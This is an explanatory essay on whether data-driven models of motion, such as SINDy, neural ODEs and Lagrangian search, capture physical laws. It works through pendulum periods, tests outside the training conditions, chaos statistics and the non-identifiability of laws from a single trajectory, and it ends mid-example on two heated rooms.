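# Has a Model That Predicts One Trajectory Learned the Physical Law? Testing Data-Driven Models of Motion Outside Their Training Conditions

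## What it means for a model to capture a law of motion

A data-driven model of motion is a mathematical model fitted to recorded measurements, such as an object's positions and velocities, rather than derived from known forces. Scientists use such models to forecast the weather, replace slow simulations and propose equations for systems whose laws are unknown. A model can predict the rest of its own recording very well and still fail when the same system starts from a different state. It has captured the law behind the motion only if it describes every motion the system could make, including those nobody recorded.

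### States, trajectories and laws

Suppose a ball rolls back and forth in a smooth bowl, along a single line through the bottom. To predict its motion, you need both its position and its velocity. Position alone is not enough, since a ball at the bottom might be at rest or passing through at full speed. Together, position and velocity make up the ball's *state*, the quantities that fix a system's future under its law. After the ball's release, its state traces a path over time, called a *trajectory*. The state at release is the trajectory's *initial condition*, and the *amplitude* is the ball's greatest distance from the bottom.

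The *governing law* is the rule that gives the change of state at every state the system can be in. For small swings in a bowl without friction it is very nearly

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = −ω²x,

where x is the distance from the bottom, v is the velocity and ω is a constant that depends on gravity and the curve of the bowl. The first equation is just the definition of velocity. By the second, the ball accelerates towards the bottom in proportion to its distance from it. Now picture a plane with x along one axis and v along the other, and at every point a small arrow for the direction and speed in which the state moves. Those arrows are the *vector field*, the function that assigns to each state its rate of change. A trajectory follows the arrows.

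Without friction, the ball's energy per unit of mass, ½v² + ½ω²x², is a *conserved quantity*: it stays constant along each trajectory. This keeps every trajectory on a closed loop in the plane. With friction, the ball loses energy and ends at rest at the bottom. The bottom is then an *attractor*, a state or set of states towards which nearby trajectories settle, and all the initial conditions that lead to it form its *basin of attraction*. A track with two dips has two attractors instead of the bowl's one. LibreTexts' *Bifurcation and Point Attractors* gives an example with potential energy U(x) = 8 − 4x² + 0.5x⁴, which has minima at x = −2 and x = 2 and a hump of height 8 between them. With friction, the ball's starting position and velocity determine which dip it stops in. A system with two or more attractors, like this one, is called *multistable*.

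Suppose someone releases the frictionless ball from rest 10 centimetres from the bottom and records its motion. The curve x(t) = 10 cos ωt fits the recording and keeps fitting for as long as the ball rolls. But its only input is time, so it predicts a 10-centimetre swing even for a ball released at 5 centimetres. The equation of motion takes a state as its input, so it can start from 5 centimetres, or from 10 centimetres with a push. Hills, Grütter and Hudson (2015), in *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data*, suggest that this ability to predict over a range of initial conditions is perhaps what separates a true physical model from a mere fit.

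Most learned models have the form of an equation of motion, in that a user can start them from any state. But one trajectory covers only a loop in the plane of possible states, while the law applies to the whole plane. Training determines the model's predicted rates of change near the loop, but elsewhere they depend on the learning method's biases.

Data-driven models of motion fall into a few families. A method with a fixed formula library, such as SINDy, searches a list of candidate terms like x, x² and sin x for the few whose weighted sum best matches the measured rates of change. A neural differential equation uses a neural network as the vector field, the right-hand side of the equation. A recurrent network keeps an internal memory that it updates at every time step. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, takes in a stretch of past values at once and predicts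 the next ones. Long predictions from any of these models are usually *rollouts*, in which the model's outputs become its next inputs, so early errors carry into later predictions.

### Three meanings of "captured the law"

The claim that a model has captured a law may mean that the model predicts correctly from every relevant state. A model of a ball in a bowl, for example, need not cover throws that send the ball over the rim. The claim may also mean that the model's equations are the textbook ones, or that a network's internal variables match the physical ones, with one tracking position and another tracking velocity.

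A model can predict motion correctly without using the textbook equations, because one law can take several forms. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, Newton's version is m d²x/dt² = −kx. Hamilton's version starts from the energy, H = p²/2m + kx²/2, where p is momentum, and derives the motion from two rules: dx/dt = ∂H/∂p = p/m and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x = −kx. Substituting p = m dx/dt into the last equation gives Newton's equation, so no experiment on the spring could favour one version over the other.

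A network can predict a motion accurately with an expression that a physicist would not recognise as the law. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained a network on a mass and spring, with its prediction of the acceleration built from 172 candidate terms. The network reproduced the frequency and amplitude of the oscillation accurately, but it used about 42 terms with significant weight, while the law in their units is simply that acceleration equals −x. Most of the important terms rose and fell together, and their sum gave the right acceleration.

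The right equation does not guarantee a good forecast either. If a model has exactly the pendulum's law but sets the length to 0.90 of the true value, it runs about 5% fast, because the period of a small swing varies with the square root of the length. After ten full swings it is half a cycle ahead, on the opposite side from the real pendulum. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports a similar case in a video model of a suspended object. Removing some small add-on components from the network raised its trajectory error 4.5-fold, mostly because the length that best fitted its motion dropped to 0.90 of the true one. The model still passed all three levels of the paper's test for the law.

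Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use tic-tac-toe to distinguish internal variables from accurate prediction. A program could predict every next board perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The usual way to look inside a network is a *linear probe*, a linear fit that tests whether a quantity can be read from the network's internal activity. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, encoded two hidden coordinates in the inputs of a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a probe could recover both coordinates almost perfectly. They then ran the fit in reverse, from the coordinates to the activity. In wide networks, the coordinates accounted for about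 20% of the variation in the random network's activity, against 99% in a network trained on the task with a penalty on large weights. A successful probe on its own is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the variable being probed.

Under the first meaning, a model captures a law if it predicts correctly from every relevant state. Anyone who relies on the model's forecasts needs it to do this, and this is also the meaning that an experiment can check without examining the model's internals.

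### Tests from mild to severe

Nobody can check every state, so researchers pick some, and the choice makes the test easy or hard. For the ball, in rough order of severity:

1. Later times on the same trajectory: record ten swings and predict the eleventh.
2. New initial conditions within the training range: train on releases at 4 and 10 centimetres and test at 7.
3. New amplitudes or energies: test at 20 centimetres, where the sides of the bowl may steepen.
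4. Unseen basins: train in the left dip of a two-dip track and test in the right one.
5. New forces or parameters: tilt the bowl, or swap it for a deeper one.

From new amplitudes onward these are *out-of-distribution tests*, meaning tests on conditions that the training data did not cover.

Predicting the end of a trajectory from its beginning is the most common test, but it can be nearly worthless. When the motion repeats, the end of the recording contains only states that already appeared in the beginning. The frictionless ball goes through every state on its loop in one cycle, so a program that copies the previous cycle gets a perfect score without modeling the bowl at all. The program that Hills and colleagues wrote passed this test on all five of their mechanical systems, but its pendulum model failed on swings of other sizes.

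Copying works well even when the motion never quite repeats. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, wrote a forecaster that takes the last few points of a recording, finds the earlier stretch that most resembles them and outputs whatever came next. They tested it on 135 chaotic systems, whose trajectories keep passing close to their own earlier states. With 512 points to copy from, it forecast more accurately than six large pre-trained forecasting models. One of them, Chronos, beat it on shorter recordings, so Chronos also has some other strategy. Zhang and Gilpin conclude that a model that cannot beat copying has arguably failed to learn the physics. That seems right, but beating the copier doesn't show that a model has learned the physics, since it could still be wrong everywhere off the recorded path.

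Running a model from a new starting point is an easy test that reveals a lot. *Integral Formulation of QENDy for Robust Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) fits equations to a trajectory that starts at the state (1, −1, 0), then runs them from (1, 2, 1), because equations can match the training trajectory and still be wrong. Neural differential equations often fail this kind of test. The one in *MPINeuralODE* (2026) fits its predator–prey cycles well, but from new starting points it produces spirals where the true system follows closed loops. Another, in *PHDME* (2026), closely matches the waves it trained on but fails on a trajectory with a new initial condition and a new energy.

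Changing the forces or parameters, for example by making the bowl deeper, changes the vector field itself, whereas a new starting point leaves it the same. A model that had learned the old field perfectly would still get the new bowl wrong unless it had some way to take in the change. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) distinguishes "forecasting" the rest of a partly observed trajectory from "adaptation" to altered conditions, but it counts both new initial states and new parameters as adaptation. A test of whether a model has learned the law needs to score new initial states and new parameters separately.

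The order of severity is only a rule of thumb. In *OrthoReg*, Richter and Kilbertus (2026) trained three kinds of model on one basin of a Duffing oscillator, which behaves much like the ball on the two-dip track. For all three, the average error in the unseen basin was more than ten times the error under changed parameters, so crossing the hump was the harder test. Their experiments on a damped pendulum show that mild tests can also mislead. The method that fit the training conditions worst had by far the smallest error in predicted rates of change on the paper's stress test, more than a hundred times smaller than that of a standard hybrid of formulas and a neural network. Choosing between the methods by their fit to familiar conditions would have ruled this one out.

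### Chaos and long-run statistics

These tests usually compare predicted and true states moment by moment, which works only for a limited time in chaotic systems because small differences grow exponentially. The *Lyapunov time* is the time they take to grow by a factor of about 2.7. An error of one part in a million in the initial condition therefore becomes as large as the motion itself after about 14 Lyapunov times, even if the model is the exact law. Measuring the initial condition a thousand times more precisely extends this by only about seven Lyapunov times. Even a perfect model would therefore fail if judged by the usual average of squared errors. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) give this as one reason why that measure is unsuitable for models of chaotic systems in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*.

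A correct model preserves the long-run statistics of a system, such as the share of time the system spends in each region of its state space or the mix of frequencies in its motion. In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) score these statistics separately from short-term accuracy. Their "weather forecast" score measures point-by-point error over a short stretch, and their "climate forecast" score compares statistics over a long one. On one of the benchmark's two systems, a recurrent network scored 99 out of 100 for weather but 52 for climate.

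In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) found a starker gap in the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of convection in the atmosphere. Their neural differential equation had an average error below 5% over 8,000 test points. But when it was left to run, small errors in its rates of change added up, and it produced paths unlike almost any true one. The states it visited would have to be shifted by an average of 19 units to match the true ones, in a system whose coordinates span a few tens of units. A network of the same type came within 0.7 units after training that also matched how the rates of change vary from one state to the next.

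A model can also match a system's statistics without having learned its law. Zhang and Gilpin's copier reproduced the frequencies of chaotic systems better than the two strongest pre-trained models did, although its output eventually repeats and so is not chaotic. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) tested transformers at parameter values absent from their training, on simple systems that pass from steady cycles to chaos as a parameter changes. It found that matching how often a system visits each state was a separate achievement from reproducing the sequence of changes from cycles to chaos. Statistics from a single long run also describe only the attractor on which the run ended, so for a multistable system the comparison has to start from many initial conditions, in every basin. The error measures that Göring and colleagues propose do this by averaging over starting points across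 the state space.

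## A pendulum learned from swings of one size

In 2015 Hills and colleagues gave their program a single simulated recording of a swinging pendulum. It returned a polynomial with five terms, the model that failed on swings of other sizes. The polynomial is short enough to work through by hand, and its coefficients show what the program found instead of the pendulum's law.

### How the period depends on the amplitude

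A simple pendulum is a weight on a light, rigid rod that swings without friction. With θ for the angle from the vertical, in radians, its governing law is

d²θ/dt² = −ω² sin θ,

where ω² is the acceleration due to gravity divided by the length of the rod. For small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the law becomes that of the ball in the bowl. Every swing, there and back, then takes the same time, T₀ = 2π/ω, whatever its amplitude. At wider angles sin θ falls below θ. Gravity pulls the weight back less strongly than the small-angle law implies, so the swing takes longer.

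Lynch (2014), in *The Not-so-simple Pendulum*, gives the exact period for an amplitude θ₀. Written relative to T₀, it is

T/T₀ = (2/π) K(k), with k = sin(θ₀/2) and K(k) = ∫ dφ/√(1 − k² sin² φ),

where the integral runs from φ = 0 to π/2. K has no formula in elementary functions, but a series gets close quickly. Gatland (2007), in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*, derives one that begins 1 + k²/4 + 9k⁴/64. At 60°, where k is exactly one half, these three terms give 1.071, and the exact ratio is 1.073. The ratio is about 1.002 at 10°, 1.180 at 90° and 2.51 at 171°. It grows without limit as the amplitude approaches 180°, because the weight almost comes to rest at the top.

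A difference of a few per cent in the period adds up with every swing. A model that has learned from 60° swings that a swing takes 1.073 T₀ might apply this period to every amplitude. If the model and a real pendulum start together at 10°, the real pendulum makes 7 × 1.073/1.002, or about seven and a half, swings in the time the model takes for seven. The model is then half a swing behind, on the left when the pendulum is on the right. At 90° the model runs fast instead, and it is half a swing ahead after five swings of the real pendulum. At 171° it is half a swing ahead before the pendulum has finished half of its first swing.

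The small-angle formula from school physics has the same defect. Graber-Mitchell (2018), in *Finding the period of a simple pendulum*, calculates that at an amplitude of 45° the formula is off by half a period after about 13 swings. According to Lynch, Galileo also wrongly concluded that the period was constant, after using his pulse to time a swinging chandelier in the cathedral at Pisa. The period changes by only 1.5% between amplitudes of 10° and 30°. Over ten swings, that adds up to about 15% of one swing, which would be hard to notice with a pulse for a clock.

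### A score built on least action

Hills and colleagues' program looks for a system's *Lagrangian*, a single expression in positions and velocities from which the equations of motion follow. For the pendulum, after division by a constant, it is

L = ½θ̇² + ω² cos θ,

where the dot means "rate of change of". This is kinetic energy minus potential energy. According to the principle of least action, if you add up L over time along the path that a system really takes, the total is smaller than along any neighbouring path. (Strictly, a small change to the path leaves the total unchanged to first order.) This holds when the motion satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation for every coordinate q:

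d/dt (∂L/∂q̇) − ∂L/∂q = 0.

For the pendulum's L the equation reads θ̈ + ω² sin θ = 0, which is the law above.

Physicists normally derive the motion from the Lagrangian, but the program looks for a Lagrangian that fits the recorded motion. For each candidate, it puts the recorded motion into the left-hand side of the Euler–Lagrange equation at every time step and adds up the squares of the results. For the ball in the bowl and the candidate L = aẋ² − bx², the left-hand side is 2(aẍ + bx). Since the ball's acceleration is −ω²x, this equals 2(b − aω²)x, which is zero throughout the recording when b/a = ω². A low total therefore points to the right ratio of the coefficients, and only that ratio affects the motion.

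Some useless candidates also get a total of zero. Setting a = b = 0 does so exactly, and tiny coefficients give a total close to zero. Hills and colleagues therefore add a normalisation that squares the two parts of the Euler–Lagrange equation separately, adds them up and pushes the sum towards one. This doesn't rule out any useful candidate, because multiplying a Lagrangian by a nonzero constant doesn't change the motion.

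The other useless candidates satisfy the equation for any motion. With L = xẋ, for instance, the left-hand side is ẋ − ẋ, which is zero even for random jitter. To detect them, the program also scores every candidate on a made-up *control trajectory*, in which every coordinate moves at a constant velocity of 0.1. The real system doesn't move like this, so its true Lagrangian should score badly there, whereas xẋ still scores a perfect zero.

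The full score, which the program tries to make as small as possible, is

S = U(N) · U(E_control) · (E_data + ε)/(E_control + ε).

Here E_data and E_control are the Euler–Lagrange totals on the recording and on the control trajectory, and N is the normalisation sum. The function U(z) = [ln(z + ε)]² + 1 is smallest when z is about one, and ε, typically 10⁻¹⁰, keeps the fraction well behaved. Without the factor U(E_control), a candidate that fitted the recording badly could still score well by fitting the control trajectory far worse. A referee in PeerJ's *Review History* called parts of this construction "a little arbitrary", and in the published version Hills and colleagues concede that it is somewhat ad hoc and that they tried many others.

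The score doesn't compare the predicted motion with the recorded one. The program makes that comparison separately to decide when to stop searching. The candidates are polynomials limited by m, the highest power of any single position or velocity, and p, the highest total power in any term. The program starts at m = p = 2, which for one coordinate leaves only x, x² and ẋ². It adjusts the coefficients by a standard trial-and-error method, Nelder–Mead, until the score stops improving. Then it solves the resulting equations of motion from the first recorded state and checks the solution against the training part of the recording. If the two agree closely enough, the search ends. If not, the program tries a polynomial with more terms. It therefore returns the smallest polynomial on its list that reproduces the motion it trained on.

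### Five systems, three laws

Hills and colleagues tried the program on simulated recordings of five systems: a Duffing oscillator (a mass on a spring whose force is not proportional to the stretch), a simple pendulum, two masses joined by springs to each other and to two walls, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), and a Penning trap, which holds a charged particle with electric and magnetic fields. All five models predicted the rest of their own recordings, so Hills and colleagues then tested them from other starting states.

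| System | m, p | Coefficients | Search time | Correct from other starting states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 4, 4 | 10 | 4.5 s | Yes |
| Simple pendulum | 2, 4 | 5 | 0.5 s | No |
| Masses and springs | 2, 2 | 10 | 1.2 s | Yes |
| Double pendulum | 2, 4 | 43 | 460 s | No |
| Penning trap | 2, 2 | 21 | 6.2 s | Yes |

The results divide according to whether a polynomial can express the true Lagrangian. For the Duffing oscillator the program found

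L = −0.30x² + 0.14x⁴ + 0.20ẋ²,

which is the textbook expression, with coefficients correct to the sixth decimal place. It corresponds to the law ẍ = −1.5x + 1.4x³, a spring that weakens as it stretches, with a single dip rather than the two of the Duffing oscillator in Richter and Kilbertus's experiments. The program got this from one trajectory, so a single recording can be enough. The Lagrangians of both pendulums contain cosines, which no finite polynomial can equal over a range of angles, and for these two systems the program could return only an approximation.

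### The pendulum polynomial

Multiplied by 100 to make it readable, the program's Lagrangian for the pendulum was

L = 0.049x + 8.6x² − 3.0ẋ² − 0.0030xẋ² − 0.41x²ẋ²,

with x for the angle. Hills and colleagues removed terms one by one and solved the equations again. The terms in x and xẋ² turned out not to matter, but the small term in x²ẋ² was essential. Without the two unimportant terms, and with all signs reversed, which leaves the motion unchanged, the formula becomes

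L = (3.0 + 0.41x²)ẋ² − 8.6x².

Kinetic energy is half the mass times the velocity squared, so the bracket acts as half of a mass that grows with the angle. This mass is 15% larger at 60° than at the bottom, and 34% larger at 90°. The potential energy, 8.6x², is that of an ideal spring, whose pull grows in proportion to the angle. In a real pendulum, the mass stays constant and the pull falls below the spring's as the angle grows. Both arrangements make wide swings take longer, and they look alike in a recording of one swing size.

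The limit m = 2 explains this strange choice. It excludes a term in x⁴, which would have weakened the pull at wide angles much as the cosine does. The only remaining term that could slow wide swings equally on both sides was x²ẋ².

It slows larger swings by the wrong amount. The formula's energy gives the period of a swing of amplitude A as the small-swing period multiplied by the average of √(1 + 0.137A² sin² φ) as φ goes from 0 to π/2. The table compares this factor with the real pendulum's, each relative to its own period for small swings.

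| Amplitude | Real pendulum | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.002 | 1.001 |
| 45° | 1.040 | 1.021 |
| 60° | 1.073 | 1.036 |
| 90° | 1.180 | 1.080 |
| 171° | 2.51 | 1.26 |

For swings up to 90°, the polynomial slows with amplitude only about half as much as the real pendulum, and for swings that nearly reach the top, far less than half as much. The search can still match the recording by tuning the ratio of 8.6 to 3.0, which sets the polynomial's overall pace. This makes the period right at the training amplitude but wrong at every other amplitude.

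A later run of the program allows a rough estimate of the polynomial's error. That run found L = 0.25θ̇² + 2.0 cos θ for a pendulum, which gives small swings a period of 3.14 time units. The polynomial gives them a period of 3.71. If both runs used the same simulated pendulum, the polynomial's period is about 18% too long for small swings, and its prediction would be half a swing behind after about three swings. Its period would be right at an amplitude of roughly 115°, presumably that of the training swing, and about 40% too short at 171°.

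Checking whether the model conserves energy, a common test, would not have caught the error. Any Lagrangian that doesn't depend explicitly on time has a conserved energy, and the polynomial's is (3.0 + 0.41x²)ẋ² + 8.6x². This quantity stays constant along the model's trajectories at every amplitude.

### Error plotted against amplitude

Hills and colleagues showed the failure by running the model at many amplitudes and plotting its squared error against amplitude. The error is low at the training amplitude and high elsewhere. This plot is a better test than a single score on new data because it shows how far the motion can differ from the training motion before the model's predictions fail. The test takes very little effort with a simulated pendulum and not much more with a real one, which only has to be released from different heights.

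Unless the error in such a plot is measured relative to the amplitude, failures on small swings will barely show. A model that is completely out of step is wrong by at most 20° on a 10° swing but by up to 180° on a 90° swing, which is 81 times as large in squared error. A test lasting only one swing could also miss much of the problem, because at 10° the model with its period fixed at the 60° value is only 7% of a swing behind by then.

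### Training on several amplitudes

The more obvious remedy is to train on swings of several sizes. A 60° swing passes through every smaller angle, but at only one speed for each, so the recording can't separate the effect of angle from the effect of speed. Swings of different sizes pass the same angle at different speeds, which makes it possible to test a growing mass and a weakening pull separately. A program that assumed acceleration depends only on angle, as it does for the real pendulum, could have learned the law for all smaller swings from one wide swing, but the polynomials allowed acceleration to depend on speed too.

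Hills and colleagues added up the scores from several pendulum trajectories and ran the search again. The five-term polynomial no longer fitted, so the program moved up to m = p = 4, which has ten coefficients and makes an x⁴ term available. The search took about 15 times as long, seven seconds instead of half a second. The new model predicted well at all its training amplitudes, at others between them, and at some well beyond them.

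It was still an approximation, because a polynomial doesn't repeat every 360° as a cosine does, and so can't describe a pendulum that keeps going over the top. Results for the double pendulum improved in the same way, but required so much computation that Hills and colleagues could cover only a limited range of starting states.

Varied starting states have since become common in this kind of work. *Learning mechanical systems from real-world data using discrete forced Lagrangian dynamics* (2025) trains a model on pendulum motions that start anywhere within 60° of the vertical, then tests it on new starts over runs five times as long. *Learning Physically Consistent Lagrangian Control Models Without Acceleration Measurements* (2025) uses a real Furuta pendulum, which hangs from the end of a rotating arm. The experimenters launched it from various positions, recorded each motion until the pendulum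 had almost stopped, and tested the model on launches from other positions.

Friction helps in an experiment like this one because it gradually shrinks the pendulum's swings, so even one recording covers a range of amplitudes. The 2015 program couldn't have used such a recording because, as Hills and colleagues point out, a Lagrangian alone can't describe a system that loses energy. Their simulated pendulum repeated the same swing for as long as it ran, so a longer recording would have added nothing.

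### Adding cosines to the vocabulary

Hills and colleagues also tried a richer set of formulas, in which each candidate is a tree of numbers, positions, velocities and their squares, joined by addition, subtraction and multiplication. If a coordinate is an angle, the tree can also contain sines and cosines. The program keeps a population of about 100 trees and breeds them over many thousands of generations, swapping branches between trees and occasionally replacing a branch with a random one. It selects for both a low least-action score and a small tree.

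From a recording of a pendulum swinging to 171° on either side, this search found the textbook Lagrangian, L = 0.25θ̇² + 2.0 cos θ, which predicts the motion correctly at every amplitude.

Hills and colleagues say they had to bias the search by designing the set of building blocks to favour expressions that might be Lagrangians of simple physical systems. Both θ̇² and cos θ were available ready-made, so the answer needed only two numbers, two multiplications and an addition. Someone also had to specify that the coordinate was an angle. Even so, the search often took many hours, and it gave no result for the double pendulum. The very wide training swing probably also helped, since a pendulum near the top moves so differently from a mass on a spring. Without a run of the tree search on narrower swings, it is hard to say how much of the success came from the cosine and how much from the data.

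*SINDy for Pendulum Discovery*, a course notebook, shows how the choice of candidate terms affects the result when the data stay the same. It applies SINDy, which picks terms from a fixed list, to one pendulum recording with an amplitude of 60°. When the list includes sines and cosines as well as polynomials, the method returns an acceleration of −9.58 sin θ − 0.218θ + 0.027θ³, while the true acceleration is −9.81 sin θ. The two extra terms nearly make up for the sine coefficient being too small, and the model does well on a test swing of about 49°.

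When the candidate terms are all polynomials, the method gives dθ/dt = 4.839θ²v − 4.408θ⁴v for the angle, where v is the angular velocity. The correct equation is dθ/dt = v, but the method dropped the v term even though it was among the candidates. At the bottom of the swing θ is zero, so the fitted equation makes the pendulum stop there, however fast it arrives. The equation is at its worst at the smallest angles, so the notebook's explanation that polynomials work only for small angles doesn't account for the failure.

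Later methods have gone much further with the double pendulum. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Differentiable Sparse Identification of Lagrangian Dynamics*, recovered exactly the right terms for both the single and the double pendulum, even with 10% noise added to the simulated measurements. They too supplied a lot in advance. They built the list of candidate terms by hand and left out redundant ones, drew the starting states at random, and gave the method the force that drove each pendulum. The known force fixes the scale of the Lagrangian, as the normalisation did in 2015.

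Even with the right terms, the coefficients at 10% noise were off by about 11% for the single pendulum and 22% for the double pendulum. If the ratio of the single pendulum's two coefficients were off by 11%, its period would be off by about 5%, the same error as setting the pendulum's length 10% too short.

A neural network doesn't need a list of terms. The network in *Learning Relativistic Geodesics and Chaotic Dynamics via Stabilized Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) learned a Lagrangian for the double pendulum that matches the textbook one up to a constant factor, even though quite different Lagrangians would give the same motion.

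### Did the program capture the "physical essence"?

Hills and colleagues conclude that their models generalise well, are more than fits, and are "truly capturing the physical essence of the system under study". This seems fair for the Duffing oscillator, the masses and springs and the Penning trap, because those models gave correct predictions from all the starting states the researchers tried.

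The claim is not true of the pendulum model trained on one swing size, as Hills and colleagues acknowledge a few pages earlier. They describe that model as a simple approximation that works for the available data, and say the program did not have enough information to find the true one. They add that a human physicist might well have come up with the same model from the same data. That may be so, and Galileo's claim that a pendulum's period is constant is some evidence for it, although a physicist with doubts could also have released the pendulum from a different height. This defends the program, but the model is still only a fit to the data.

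The three successes should also count for a little less, because Hills and colleagues chose both the test systems and the polynomials, and in those three cases the polynomials included the right answer. Someone studying an unknown system can't know whether the available formulas include its law. They can't find out by testing on the rest of the recording, since the pendulum polynomial, with half as many coefficients, passed that test just as the Duffing Lagrangian did. With noise-free data, the Euler–Lagrange total might have given a hint, because it is almost zero for an exact law, while an approximation leaves a remainder. In real measurements, noise leaves a remainder too, so the dependable way to tell an exact law from an approximation is to run the system at another amplitude.

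## Different laws that produce the same trajectory

The pendulum polynomial only approximated its recording, but some wrong laws reproduce a trajectory exactly. Neither a longer recording nor a better instrument can rule them out. A law is *identifiable* from the data if no other law in the class considered fits them. Laws are often not identifiable from a single trajectory.

### One circle, many forces

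To move in a circle of radius r₀ at constant speed v, an object needs only a force that accelerates it towards the centre by v²/r₀. Gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, can supply this acceleration, and so can a spring, whose pull grows in proportion to the distance. If the two pulls are equally strong at r₀, they produce the same circle with the same timing indefinitely. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, use this pair of laws as their main example and note that any blend of the two also produces the circle. A recording of this motion can't distinguish the laws, because it contains only one radius and the laws differ only at other radii.

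A small nudge inwards or outwards brings out the difference. Suppose the pull per unit mass is krⁿ, so that n is −2 for gravity and 1 for a spring. A pull towards the centre can't change the object's angular momentum per unit mass, h, so its distance from the centre obeys

d²r/dt² = h²/r³ − krⁿ.

On the circle the two terms on the right cancel. Now let r = r₀ + s, with s small. The first term falls by 3h²s/r₀⁴, and the pull grows by nkr₀ⁿ⁻¹s. Both h²/r₀⁴ and kr₀ⁿ⁻¹ equal Ω², where Ω is the orbital frequency, which leaves

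d²s/dt² = −(3 + n)Ω²s.

This equation also describes the ball in the bowl, so the distance from the centre oscillates at √(3 + n) times the orbital frequency.

| Pull | n | Oscillations per orbit | Angle between closest approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square | −2 | 1 | 360° |
| 1/r | −1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 255° |
| Spring | 1 | 2 | 180° |

Under gravity, an object nudged off a circular orbit comes closest to the centre at the same place in every orbit. On a spring, it comes closest twice per orbit, on opposite sides of the centre. Under a 1/r pull, the closest point keeps moving round and the path never closes. If the force varies as rⁿ and n is −3 or less, the object leaves the circle for good.

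An observer could therefore work out n by marking the closest approaches. But a small nudge shows only how steeply the pull changes near r₀, so a force that follows the inverse-square law there and some other law farther out would give the same result as one that follows the inverse-square law everywhere.

### Adding a term that vanishes on the recording

There is a general recipe for building rival laws, and the frictionless ball released 10 centimetres from the bottom of its bowl shows how it works. Its energy E = ½v² + ½ω²x² keeps a constant value, E₀, throughout the recording. Now change the law to

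dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = −ω²x − c(E − E₀)v,

where c is any constant. On the recorded loop E equals E₀, so the new term is zero and the ball moves exactly as before. Elsewhere the energy changes at the rate −c(E − E₀)v². If c is positive, a ball released at 5 centimetres swings wider and wider until its amplitude approaches 10. If c is negative, the same ball gradually comes to rest. The real ball would go on swinging at 5 centimetres, yet all three laws fit the recording perfectly.

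Every rival arises in this way, because the difference between two laws that fit the same data must be zero on those data. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, turn this into a criterion. A law is unique within a class exactly when the class contains no function, apart from zero itself, that vanishes on all the data. (The class has to be closed under addition and subtraction.)

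Whether one trajectory is enough to identify the law therefore depends on the set of candidate laws. One recording of the ball is enough if only linear laws are allowed, which excludes the added term above because it is cubic or higher in x and v. To identify the law among all continuous laws, the data would have to come arbitrarily close to every possible state. Otherwise, a different law could produce the same trajectory and differ only in a region the trajectory never enters.

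Recording at more amplitudes rules out the simpler rival laws, but not all of them. With recordings at energies E₁, E₂ and E₃, a rival can still differ from the true law by a term proportional to (E − E₁)(E − E₂)(E − E₃)v, which vanishes on all three loops. A nonzero polynomial that vanishes on three of the ball's loops has degree six or more, so if the candidates are polynomials of degree five or less, only the true law fits recordings at three amplitudes. This is a good reason to train on several amplitudes, as Hills and colleagues eventually did with the pendulum.

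### A wave that obeys two equations

The same thing happens with laws for quantities that vary in space as well as time. Let a hump of any shape f travel to the right at speed c, so that its height is u = f(x − ct). Differentiating once gives

∂u/∂t = −c ∂u/∂x,

the one-way wave equation. Differentiating twice gives

∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x²,

the two-way wave equation, which describes small waves on a stretched string. A recording of the hump fits both. To separate them, someone could pull the string into a hump and release it from rest. According to the two-way equation, the hump splits into two humps of half the height, which run off in opposite directions. The one-way equation sends the whole hump to the right, because it can't describe a hump that starts at rest.

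Scholl and colleagues discuss a case in which the rival law differs much more from the true one. The Korteweg–de Vries equation, a nonlinear law for waves in shallow water, has solitary waves that keep their shape as they travel. Any one of these also satisfies the one-way wave equation, so a program that searches for equations might return that simpler law. Observing a second wave of a different height would distinguish the two, because a wave twice as tall travels twice as fast under the Korteweg–de Vries equation, while the one-way equation gives every wave the same speed.

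For linear laws, a test can warn that more than one law fits the data by checking whether the measured quantities that might enter the equation are linearly independent. If u = eˣ⁺ᵗ, for example, then u and ∂u/∂x are equal everywhere, and no one can tell which of them drives the change in u. *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) tried such a test on noisy simulated data. The test recognised unique laws until the noise level reached 10⁻¹, but it recognised ambiguous ones only up to about 10⁻⁵. Noise makes identical quantities look slightly different, so the test can classify them as independent. If the test gives no warning on real measurements, that is therefore only weak evidence that the law is unique.

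### Linear systems and unlucky starting points

For linear laws there is an exact condition on the starting point. Write the law as x′ = Ax, where x lists the d state variables and A is a d × d table of numbers, one for the influence of each variable on each rate of change. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiability and Asymptotics in Learning Homogeneous Linear ODE Systems from Discrete Observations*, state the condition, which they credit to a 2014 paper by Stanhope and colleagues. A complete, noise-free trajectory from x₀ determines A if and only if the vectors

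x₀, Ax₀, A²x₀, …, Aᵈ⁻¹x₀

are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

This holds because the trajectory's successive time derivatives at the start are Ax₀, A²x₀, and so on, so the recording determines that A maps each vector in the list to the next. If the d vectors are independent, every state is a weighted sum of them, so the recording also determines what A does to every state. If they are not, the trajectory stays forever on a line, plane or other flat subspace through the origin, and A could act differently outside it without changing the trajectory.

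Take two identical rooms that lose heat to the outdoors and exchange heat through a shared wall. With x and y for their temperatures above the outdoor temperature, and time in hours,

dx/dt = −x + k(y − x),  dy/dt = −y + k(x − y),

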